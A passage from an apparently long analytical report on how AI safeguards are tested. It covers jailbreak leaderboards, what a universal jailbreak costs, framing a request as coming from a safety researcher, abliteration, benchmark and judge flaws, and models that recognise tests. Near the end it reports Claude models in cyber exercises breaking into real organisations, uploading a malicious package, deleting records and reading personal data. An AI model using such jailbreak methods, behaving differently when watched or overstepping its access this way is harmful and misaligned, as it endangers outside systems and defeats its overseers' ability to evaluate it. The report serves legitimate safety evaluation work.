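These totals count an attack once if it was universal in at least one subject. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points that random search had found. Across the ten pairings of these two models with five subjects, the expert's success rates and those of random search had a rank correlation of 0.93.

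FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds the counts from the two searches and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks on Grok. Many may be close variants, and Timm and colleagues discount near-duplicates in their more detailed cost estimates.

Neither search found a universal jailbreak on the older Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four subjects. SpaceXAI may have concentrated its work on biology. An average over all five subjects would have hidden the improvement.

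### How the grader affects the count

A smaller language model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded each answer on how fully it complied, how relevant it was and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer had to pass all three ratings to count as a successful attack. Timm and colleagues compared these verdicts with human judgements of 600 answers. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

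Missed successes make the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. Suppose an attack really works on a share $t$ of requests, and the grader makes errors at the same rates for every attack. The measured share is then

$$0.764\,t + 0.023\,(1 - t)$$

which reaches 0.75 only when $t$ is about 0.98. In biology the grader missed a third of the real successes, so even an attack that worked every time would score about 67% on average and fall short. The error rates can't really be the same for every attack, because ten attacks did pass the biology threshold on Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence of safety than a similar result for cyberattacks would be, since there the grader missed only 11.4%.

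The zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI look more reliable. People read 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successful attack that the grader had missed. But those were older models, and 200 answers are too few to rule out rare successes.

### How finding none becomes a lower bound on cost

For Grok and Gemini, FAR.AI divided the money it spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The $58 for Grok works out to a total of about $3,650 for 63 jailbreaks. This calculation fails when no jailbreaks are found, so Timm and colleagues used a statistical shortcut called the *rule of three*.

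Let $q$ be the share of all possible combinations that are universal jailbreaks on a given model. If a tester draws $n$ combinations at random, the chance that none of them works is $(1-q)^n$. The largest $q$ that would still produce this outcome 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 1,000 draws, $q$ is at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, so an attacker who draws at random should expect to test at least 333 combinations before one works. The lower bound is 333 times the cost of testing one combination. If the bound of about $14,200 is based on the 1,000 random attacks, it implies a cost of about $43 per combination.

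The test can't rule out that 0.3% of attacks work, which would be 300,000 in a pool of 100 million. The bound also assumes an attacker who picks attacks at random and already has FAR.AI's tools. On Gemini, the expert's choices were universal jailbreaks about 26 times as often as random ones, so a skilled attacker could find one in far fewer tries on a model that has any.

FAR.AI describes the gap between the best and worst products as more than a hundredfold, since $14,200 is about 245 times $58. The size of the gap depends on how the attacker works. Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who wants to be statistically confident that a jailbreak is universal. One version of this attacker screens each combination on a few requests first, and another runs the full test on every combination. Outside biology, the estimated costs are:

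| | Screens first | Tests everything fully |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 to $206 | $719 to $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 to $581 | $1,900 to $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |

Screening makes every figure several times lower except the bound, which is the same in both columns. The bound therefore seems to apply to an attacker who tests everything. For that attacker, breaking Fable 5 or Sol costs at least 15 to 20 times as much as breaking Grok, and at least 2 to 7 times as much as breaking Gemini. The order of the products stays the same under every setting the team tried, but the hundredfold figure is much less certain.

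FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also overstates one result by reporting that an attack costing $58 drew harmful information from Grok in every subject. The full report found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, and $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one subject. The average for cyberattacks alone was $24.

### The Minimal Standard and its exclusions

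Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. It requires that no known or easily found version of these attacks reliably gets a model to give usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet the standard.

Failing the standard is more informative than passing it, because a failure shows that easy, familiar attacks work on a product even though competitors already block them. A pass shows only that these attacks didn't work. Timm and colleagues based the standard on defences that other companies already use in production, so it measures whether a company has kept up with its competitors. If every company had the same weakness, the standard might not require any of them to fix it. Deciding how much protection is enough would require a model of the risk itself, which the team says a full safety case would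 need.

The test also left out several things that matter for real harm:

- *Accuracy*. The grader checked that an answer was specific and relevant, but nobody checked whether the instructions would work. The Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes, instead gives most weight to what an attacker gains.
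- *Agents*. A product that refuses in chat might still help when it can run code and use other tools.
- *Over-refusal*. The test contained no harmless requests, so a product that refused every question about chemistry would have got a perfect score on chemical weapons.
- *Dynamic attacks*. The team excluded methods that revise an attack according to how the target responds, because running them against every model and request would have cost too much.

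The last exclusion matters most for Fable 5 and Sol. Timm and colleagues say that fixed attacks tend to stop making progress against the most robust systems, where dynamic attacks can be especially effective. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's report lists this method among those it left out.

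### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that defences often failed against adaptive attacks even when their developers had reported them as strong. A developer can keep adjusting a system until the attacks in a fixed test set stop working, but outside the test, an attacker can study the finished system and then choose what to try.

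A fixed test can therefore prove that a product is weak but not that it is strong. Its value also declines with use. FAR.AI suggests that developers could use its method to generate many attacks and train their safeguards on them. This would probably make the products safer, but their scores on the same kind of attack would rise faster than their protection against new kinds. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change.

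Rewriting a test's prompts can also change how models rank. Naphade's *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) rewrote the prompts of a 2024 safety benchmark and gave both versions to 14 models, using the same grader. Scores ran from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal). On English prompts, Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62, and from fourth place to ninth, while Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 0.90 to 0.91. The average score fell by only 0.06, which doesn't show how much some models' scores changed.

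Cisco, which sells security products, compared single prompts with attacks that develop over several turns of conversation. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) gives results for 15 closed models from five companies. Anthropic's Claude models gave harmful answers to a low single-digit percentage of single prompts, the best result in the group, but 11% to 16% of the longer attacks succeeded. The attack success rate rose from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro and from a low single-digit percentage to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4.

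Amazon's three Nova models showed the opposite pattern. Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest rate of all on longer attacks, about 8%. This is odd because an attacker who can adapt could start with the single prompt that works. The two tests probably differed in their requests or techniques as well as in length, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of adaptation alone.

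A single setting can matter more than the choice of company. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest rate in Cisco's test, 88%, with its reasoning mode off, and roughly half that with it on. A score for "Grok" is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says which setting customers use.

### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. This captures some of what a fixed test misses, because the experts can learn from each failure. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, a member of the Institute's team, reports times of about 10 minutes and more than 7 hours for two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts the increase between model generations at roughly 40-fold.

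The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the Institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, although the work took longer for certain models and types of request. By this measure, safeguards have slowed attacks but not stopped them. Slowing attacks can still prevent harm, because many people would give up, and a long series of failed attempts gives the company more chances to notice.

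The 40-fold figure compares only two searches, and luck can make a large difference to how long a single search takes. Suppose two models are equally hard to break and the chance of success is constant from minute to minute. The chance that a given one of them takes at least $r$ times as long as the other is then

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + r}$$

For $r = 42$, this is about 2.3%. The improvement is probably real, but on the same assumptions the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio is about 1.1 to 1,600. The experts also broke the older model with a public attack they already knew, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing it. Davies calls the measure "pretty rough" and says the team is working on better ones.

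The times varied as much within one product as between companies. On one model, the team needed about 5 hours for a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Davies attributes the progress mainly to deliberate work on safeguards, such as separate classifiers. In a competition the Institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

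Expert search and a fixed test gave different results on GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the Institute's researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. FAR.AI later ran its 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak in any subject. OpenAI had updated the safeguards in between, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking the final version. The updates may have worked, or FAR.AI's fixed attacks may have missed a weakness that an expert would still find.

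### What equal scores prove

Fable 5 and Sol both scored zero against the 1,000 random attacks. By the rule of three, no more than about 0.3% of the attacks in the pool are likely to succeed against either product, so their success rates probably differ by at most about 0.3 percentage points. That would satisfy a strict equivalence margin, but only for the share of this pool that meets the test's success threshold. An attack that works on 53 of the 72 requests in a subject counts as failed, the same as one that never works. Both products would therefore score zero even if one let many such attacks through and the other stopped them all.

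FAR.AI found that two systems with equal scores on requests without any jailbreak differed widely under attack. Timm and colleagues sent each of the 360 requests ten times and counted a request as a failure if at least one answer was harmful. Sol and Gemini each failed on one request, but once the expert's attacks were added, Gemini had 231 universal jailbreaks and Sol had none. Grok failed on 15 plain requests. When the researchers asked Grok to classify the requests instead of answering them, it labelled or blocked 359 of the 360 as harmful, so failing to recognise harmful requests was not the main reason it failed under attack.

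On the plain requests, two products reached nearly the same score in different ways. Fable's API blocked every request before the model generated anything. Sol's API blocked most requests about biology and cyberattacks but at most 20% of those in any other subject, so the model itself had to refuse the rest. These are the percentages of requests that each API blocked before generation. Technical requests are those that don't state a harmful purpose.

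| Subject and type of request | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, technical | 100 | 80.6 |
| Biological, openly harmful | 100 | 100 |
| Cyber, technical | 100 | 80.6 |
| Cyber, openly harmful | 100 | 94.4 |
| Chemical, technical | 100 | 2.8 |
| Chemical, openly harmful | 100 | 0 |

Fable failed on none of the 360 requests and Sol on one. Fable's result is evidence about its filter, not about how its trained model would respond without it. If Anthropic switched the filter off for a vetted customer, the score would no longer apply. Sol's chemistry results came almost entirely from trained refusals. The two products would probably respond differently if their filters failed, but this test can't show how.

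In *AIR-BENCH Live*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 on 2,680 prompts covering 335 kinds of risk, while the other 12 models scored between 0.17 and 0.89. For both perfect scores, the companies' API moderation blocked every prompt before the model saw it. The scores therefore don't measure the effect of either model's training, and can't be used to tell whether RLHF and constitutional AI gave equivalent protection.

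The blocking is surprising because the prompts cover academic dishonesty and advice in regulated industries as well as weapons, and a filter that blocked all such requests from ordinary customers would make a product hard to use. In FAR.AI's test, OpenAI's newer Sol also let nearly all the plain chemical weapons requests through to the model. The companies' systems may have reacted to the testers' accounts after a run of harmful prompts. *AIR-BENCH Live* has no harmless prompts that could test this.

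Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of its more than 1,010 adversarial prompts with a similar harmless one, and reports a risk score and an over-refusal score for each model. The pairing shows when a product looks safe only because it refuses too much, but it doesn't identify which layer of the system did the blocking.

Testers who want to compare training methods need the companies to turn off some filters. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each relaxed some of the safeguards outside their released models so that the other could run its own safety evaluations on them. The results therefore compared the trained models more than the products. However, the models differed in more than their training methods, and each company chose which tests to run on its competitor's models.

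### The Resilience Gap

A product's score under attack mixes its ordinary caution with its resistance to attackers. MLCommons, an industry and academic group that develops benchmarks, tries to separate the two. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, test each system with plain prompts and again with jailbreaks, and subtract:

$$\text{Resilience Gap} = S_{\text{plain}} - S_{\text{attack}}$$

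Here $S$ is the share of answers that don't violate the benchmark's safety rules. The same automated grader judges both sets of answers, so the gap can't come from a difference between graders.

The draft version covered 39 text models. According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, 35 of them got a lower safety grade under attack, and the average share of safe answers fell by 19.81 percentage points. For five systems that accept images as well as text, the average fell by 25.27 points. Different techniques worked on different systems, so a test with only a few techniques could easily favour one product by accident.

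The gap between a system's results with and without an attack measures how much damage the attack does. It doesn't measure how much any mitigation helped, which would require comparing the system with and without that mitigation.

A system with a small gap can still be dangerous. Suppose one model gives safe answers to 99% of plain prompts and 85% of attacks, while another does so for 60% and 55%. The second model's gap is only 5 points, compared with 14 for the first, but it gives three times as many harmful answers under attack. MLCommons also reports the grades before and after the attack, and a buyer would need to read all three figures.

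These results aren't a ranking of companies. Following MLCommons' policy for unfinished benchmarks, Goel and colleagues tested only models with public weights and didn't name them. The attack prompts also came from a practice set that developers may use while building their systems, so a system trained on those prompts could score better without being much safer against new ones.

### Rankings that change with the attack and the version

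In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a wider public comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, with 17 benchmarks. Google's newer models did best on its prompt injection test. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3% of cases, Gemini 4 Carbon in 2.5%, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3%.

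Google's good result here is compatible with Gemini 3.1 Pro's poor one in FAR.AI's test. The models are from different generations, and resisting instructions hidden in a web page is a different task from refusing a user who wants a weapon. On reward hacking, which involves no attacker, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A single safety score for each company would hide these differences, and the ranking would depend mostly on how the tester weighted the benchmarks.

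Gray Swan also tests models privately for AI companies, and it developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models appear in the results. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for the public evaluations itself, keeps control of the findings and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. Nvidia ranked last on prompt injection, which does not suggest favouritism. Gray Swan also releases the results, which makes them easier to check than a company's internal tests.

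A new version of a system can score worse than the previous one. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, OpenAI reports that it changed how both models respond to high-risk requests after finding that their resistance to jailbreaks had declined. The blogger thezvi quotes this passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and says the change only partly fixed the problem. A customer who chose GPT-5.6 Sol because of its July score would therefore need a new test before relying on its successor.

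## Why a good benchmark score may not show that a mitigation works

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring how a model responds. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them, although Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test* claims that almost nothing systematic measures whether AI models are safe. Valid measures of a mitigation's effect are scarce. Most benchmarks score a model without comparing it to a baseline, and the score may be a poor stand-in for harm.

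Developers have known about the problem for years. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) described many test suites as limited indicators of safety, and *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) said that the field had no agreed definition of a good evaluation.

### What 210 benchmarks measure

Yu and colleagues included any benchmark meant to help prevent or reduce harm from AI, so their collection has tests of fairness in medical systems as well as jailbreak tests. They recorded which risks each benchmark covers, how it scores results, and how it relates those scores to the real world.

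| Feature | Benchmarks, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Uses fixed, predefined data | 186 |
| Tests only known risks with predetermined triggers | 170 |
| Relies mainly or only on a pass-or-fail rate | 166 |
| Tests single, isolated exchanges | 143 |
| Bases its definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 |
| States which risks it covers | 72 |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 |
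| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 |

A pass-or-fail rate ignores how often people make each kind of request and how much damage an answer could do. Suppose half of a benchmark's prompts ask for insults and half ask about explosives. System A fails on 4% of the insult prompts and none of the explosives prompts, while system B does the reverse, so both have a failure rate of 2%. If a million real conversations include 1,000 requests for insults and 10 about explosives, A gives about 40 harmful answers and B about 0.4. But if an answer about explosives does a thousand times as much harm as an insult, B does ten times as much harm as A. When Yu and colleagues weighted benchmark results by how common each kind of request is, systems with similar scores differed about tenfold in estimated risk.

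Their ten recommendations follow from these faults. To improve coverage, they ask benchmark designers to list known blind spots, search for new kinds of failure, and treat familiar machine-learning problems, such as leaked test questions, as safety problems. For scoring, they recommend weighting results by real-world frequency, using justified severity scales like those in trauma medicine, and adding a safety margin for uncertainty. To tie scores to real harm, they want designers to define the harm and say whose values the definition reflects, record exact model and judge versions, take prompts from real conversations, and keep revising the test with the people it affects.

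They applied this checklist to AIR 2024, the benchmark whose prompts Naphade later rewrote. The benchmark did well on definitions, which it drew from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. However, it reported refusal rates without confidence intervals, and a language model had written most of its prompts.

The review reports how often each fault occurs, but not how much each one distorts a score. None of the ten recommendations is to also test the model without the mitigation, so a benchmark could meet all ten and still not show what effect a mitigation had.

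### Observational and causal tests

According to the newspaper Business Standard, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) says developers should distinguish *observational* tests, which examine how a model behaves, from *causal* tests, which assess whether a particular intervention changed that behaviour.

Companies often claim that a new model is safer than its predecessor. When Anthropic says this, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". That result is observational. Other things besides the mitigations may have changed between the two models, so the mitigations may not explain the better score. Dineen and colleagues instead ran a causal test by training copies of one model with different methods.

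*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) argues that people should read safety evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. A 98% refusal rate shows that a model refused 98% of the test prompts, but not that constitutional AI made it refuse them.

Developers often have the baseline they need to measure a mitigation's effect. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, it used several "helpful-only" versions, which had no harmlessness training, to look for dangerous abilities. Comparing how such a version and the finished model respond to the same harmful requests would measure the combined effect of the mitigations that differ between them.

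Testing a baseline can be dangerous, though. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic runs some evaluations with its standard safeguards off, and that a model in such a test may probe systems outside the test environment. After its own incidents, the company temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access.

### Refusals and single questions

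Even a well-controlled causal test can measure the wrong outcome. Anthropic gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide or self-harm. The model would do very well on a test that counts refusals, but a person in crisis may need a sympathetic reply and help reaching someone. Ryan quotes the company as saying that "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". If a developer added a filter that blocked all such conversations, a causal test would correctly show that the filter raised the refusal rate, but it wouldn't measure whether the filter had protected anyone or left them worse off.

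Refusal counts can also miss harmful answers. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) describes a pilot test in which the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism sent almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models. In one set of results, 57% of responses were refusals and 15% were "hedged compliance", which opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied everything the user had asked for. Grading only the opening lines could have produced a refusal rate of 72%.

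Anthropic objects to single-turn tests on the grounds that people often extract harmful information gradually. In an example that Business Standard describes, a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks innocent, but together they amount to planning a romance scam. Anthropic therefore has one model play the user and adapt to the tested model's replies. The tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point.

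Under that rule, longer conversations produce more failures, just as repeated attempts do. Two mitigations are comparable on such a test only if the conversations are equally long or the report gives the failure rate at each turn.

### One request, two stated identities

Tech Against Terrorism ran a larger version of its test in October 2026. The group tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them, using 627 questions that a terrorist might need answered, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. The National reports that 81 of the ranked models gave at least one complete answer and another 51 gave useful advice. Only two models, both from Anthropic, provisionally passed.

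CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* explains that a model could fail by giving one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or by scoring below 90 out of 100. Failing a model for a single answer is strict, because a model that answered one request in a thousand, at random, would have about a 47% chance of answering at least one of 627 requests. The number of models that failed is therefore a poor measure of how often each one failed.

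Some prompts began with the user claiming to be a terrorist who intended mass harm, while in others the user claimed to be a safety researcher. Models gave the self-declared terrorist a usable response in just under 2% of cases and the self-declared researcher one in 16.9%, or 8.9 times as often. The lower figure almost certainly excludes the 13 tested models whose safeguards had been removed. If those models answered nearly everything, they alone would raise the average for 134 models to about 9%.

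This is a causal test of wording because the user's stated identity changed while the information requested stayed the same. It shows that a tester can move a benchmark score by about 15 percentage points by choosing how the user introduces themselves. If a developer trained a model on openly malicious requests and tested it on more of the same, the model could score nearly perfectly and still answer anyone who claimed a respectable purpose.

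Answering self-described safety researchers more readily than other people is partly justified, because a model that ignored what people said about themselves would turn away many with good reasons to ask. But a chat model usually can't check the claim, and anyone can lie about their job. Adam Hadley, who founded Tech Against Terrorism, told The National that a model which refuses the terrorist and answers the researcher has merely "been made polite".

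The same test includes something close to a baseline. In *abliteration*, someone finds the patterns in a model's weights that make it refuse and cancels them. CBS News reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 before abliteration and about 3 afterwards, so its ability to refuse accounts for nearly the whole score. But an abliterated model is a low baseline. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had only been pretrained, and it gave no harmful answer to about a third of StrongREJECT's prompts. The benefit of safety training would probably look smaller when measured against a pretrained model.

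Tech Against Terrorism says its benchmark measures whether a model gives the user what they asked for, "not whether a person could act on it". The 16.9% is therefore the rate of answers that looked usable, and it doesn't measure how often plots would succeed.

### Leaked questions and general ability

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or close copies of them. The model may then refuse those questions without having learned to refuse similar ones. Kutasov and colleagues in effect did this deliberately when they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on near-copies of its test questions, and the improvement didn't carry over to a broader assessment.

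Accidental contamination is harder to prove. Kimi K2's score dropped when Naphade reworded the AIR 2024 prompts. The model may have memorised the original prompts, or the new wording may have made the harm harder for it to recognise.

Leaked benchmark questions affect a comparison differently depending on which training data they leaked into. If they leaked into the pretraining text, both the baseline and the mitigated copy have learned from them, and some of the error may cancel out. If they leaked into the safety training data, only the mitigated copy benefits, and the mitigation looks better than it is. A developer who wants to credit an improvement to safety training should therefore check the safety training data for leaked questions first.

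Safety scores can also rise because models become generally more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined each model's results on ordinary ability tests into one number and compared it with the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Many safety scores correlated strongly with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

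Such a correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is worthless, because a more capable model may really be better at recognising harmful requests. The correlation also isn't universal. In the Gray Swan competition, ability was only weakly linked to resistance to attack. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces a safety index for comparing models and plots it against a separate measure of intelligence, so readers can see the relationship for themselves.

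Comparing copies of one model removes most of this problem, since the copies start with the same ability. But if a mitigation damages the model, its harmful answers may become too muddled to count as successful attacks, and the attack success rate falls because the model has become less capable. Testers need to measure general ability before and after applying the mitigation to rule this out.

### Judges that make mistakes

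Most large tests rely on a language model to judge the answers. Suppose the judge catches a share $s$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, both with and without the mitigation. If the true rate of harmful answers falls from $H_0$ to $H_1$, the measured effect is

$$\hat{H}_0 - \hat{H}_1 = (s - f)(H_0 - H_1)$$

With a judge as accurate as FAR.AI's grader, a real fall in harmful answers from 40% to 2% would look like a fall from about 32% to 4%, a drop of 28 percentage points instead of 38. If no answers were harmful, the judge would still label 2.3% of them harmful.

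In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute had four models act as research assistants in an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. An AI judge flagged some apparent sabotage, but people reviewed a sample of the flagged cases and found only false alarms.

A more serious bias appears when the mitigation changes the judge's error rates. Business Standard reports Anthropic's warning that a judge may rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even if harmful information follows. A training method that taught a model to add warnings would lower the measured rate of harm without making the answers less dangerous. To detect this, people need to check samples of both the answers the judge passed and those it flagged, from both the baseline and the mitigated system.

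#### When the filter is also the judge

Some testers use the same classifier to block answers and to score what gets through. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers and the classifier can recognise 70 of them. It blocks those 70 and then scores the other 30 as harmless, so the filter appears to have stopped every harmful answer.

Abdulkadir (2025) used this design and warned about it in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*. The small project added safety instructions and a classifier to Mistral-7B, an open model, and tested 48 combinations of settings. The classifier marked the responses to 98% of jailbreak prompts as harmful without the instructions or the filter, and 90% with the filter on.

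That result is odd, because the filter should already have replaced most of the answers that the classifier marks as harmful. The classifier probably reads the prompt together with the response, and so marked some of the filter's stock refusals as harmful because the prompts were harmful. If so, the test understated the filter's effect, rather than overstating it as expected. With the filter off, the classifier also marked responses to 42% of harmless prompts as harmful, which suggests that it was inaccurate.

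The malware results show how noisy the test was. Harmful responses fell from 48% without a filter to 44% with the "mild" setting and 38% with the "strict" one. Yet the strict setting should have blocked fewer answers than the mild one, because it blocked an answer only when the classifier's risk estimate was at least 80%, compared with 50% for the mild setting. With 50 prompts per test, the drop from 48% to 38% is five prompts, which could easily be due to chance.

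Using a different classifier as the judge helps only if it makes different errors. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each of its conversations for misuse. On Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate. These figures measure agreement between two AI systems, so they leave out any misuse that both missed. Some of the "false positives" may also have been real misuse, since the system has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not.

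### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. In the sabotage study, Souly and colleagues counted how often models mentioned, without prompting, that they might be in a test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without a reasoning step and 17.1% with one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3% of cases, respectively. These are minimum estimates of how often the models suspected a test, because a model may suspect one without writing it down.

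Making the simulation more realistic solved only part of the problem. The researchers copied the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. On everyday tasks, the models could then hardly tell simulated records from real ones. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, probably because an obvious opportunity to sabotage safety research looks like a test however realistic the tools are.

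A model may mention that it suspects a test without acting on the suspicion. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that this figure doesn't show how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

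Models may behave better when they think someone is watching, and if safety training mainly strengthened that habit, a benchmark would overstate its benefit. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a case of the reverse, in which models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model's guess about the test's purpose helps explain the gap, so subtracting a few points from the score cannot correct for test recognition.

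Researchers can directly measure how recognising a test affects a model by suppressing its internal signs of suspicion and checking whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic ran such experiments on Opus 4.6. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's report on the model's sabotage risk and still thought that test recognition might have weakened the results of the company's alignment assessment. It recommended a deeper investigation.

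### What benchmarks do well

Benchmarks are still worth running because they are cheap and different teams can repeat them. Hadley told CBS News that his group could run the terrorism benchmark for $500. Benchmarks also make failure rates easier to compare, because every model gets the same prompts. Searches that adapt to each model find more failures, but Anthropic cautions that when its researchers tailor scenarios to particular models, a lower rate for another model may only mean that they haven't found the version that would make it fail.

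Benchmarks are especially good at catching regressions, where a new version does worse than the old one. OpenAI turns known failures into fixed tests and runs them on each generation of models. If a model's failure rate on 1,000 prompts rises from 1% to 3%, the increase is more than three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Even tests that are too easy to show further improvement can catch regressions. Anthropic introduced harder safeguard tests for Opus 4.6 because the older ones were "nearing saturation", but a sudden drop in the score on an old test would still be worth investigating.

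A benchmark can rank models usefully even if it doesn't fully match real use. OpenAI found that models with better scores on its test tended to behave better in production.

Some newer benchmarks avoid the cruder faults. The Artificial Analysis index, for example, combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the rate of helpful answers to harmless ones, so a model can't reach the top by refusing everything. But it tests closed models through their companies' own services and open-weight models without any safety classifiers. The scores fairly reflect what a determined user could get from each, but readers can't tell from them whether a difference comes from the models or their filters.

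A developer can measure a mitigation's causal effect with an ordinary benchmark by running the benchmark again with only that mitigation switched off. Anthropic did this when it replayed its bounty hunters' prompts with and without each classifier. Outsiders can do the same with an open-weight model and a filter they run themselves.

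## Evidence from real use, human trials and expert surveys

Attack tests and benchmarks measure what a system answers, but finding out whether a mitigation prevents harm requires evidence of what happens after the answer. Some of that evidence comes from incidents that companies have investigated, and some from trials in which people attempt difficult tasks with and without AI.

### What Anthropic found in 481 million transcripts

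In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, adds a fourth, which the first search missed because it left out some sessions with internet access. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

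In each case, a model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Nobody was misusing the model, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet even though it had been told it had no access. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had switched off the cyber safeguards that its products use.

The incident that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's, then downloaded user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into an outside system but stopped once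 it identified it as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to abandon it, but also broke into an outsider's machine and read someone's personal information.

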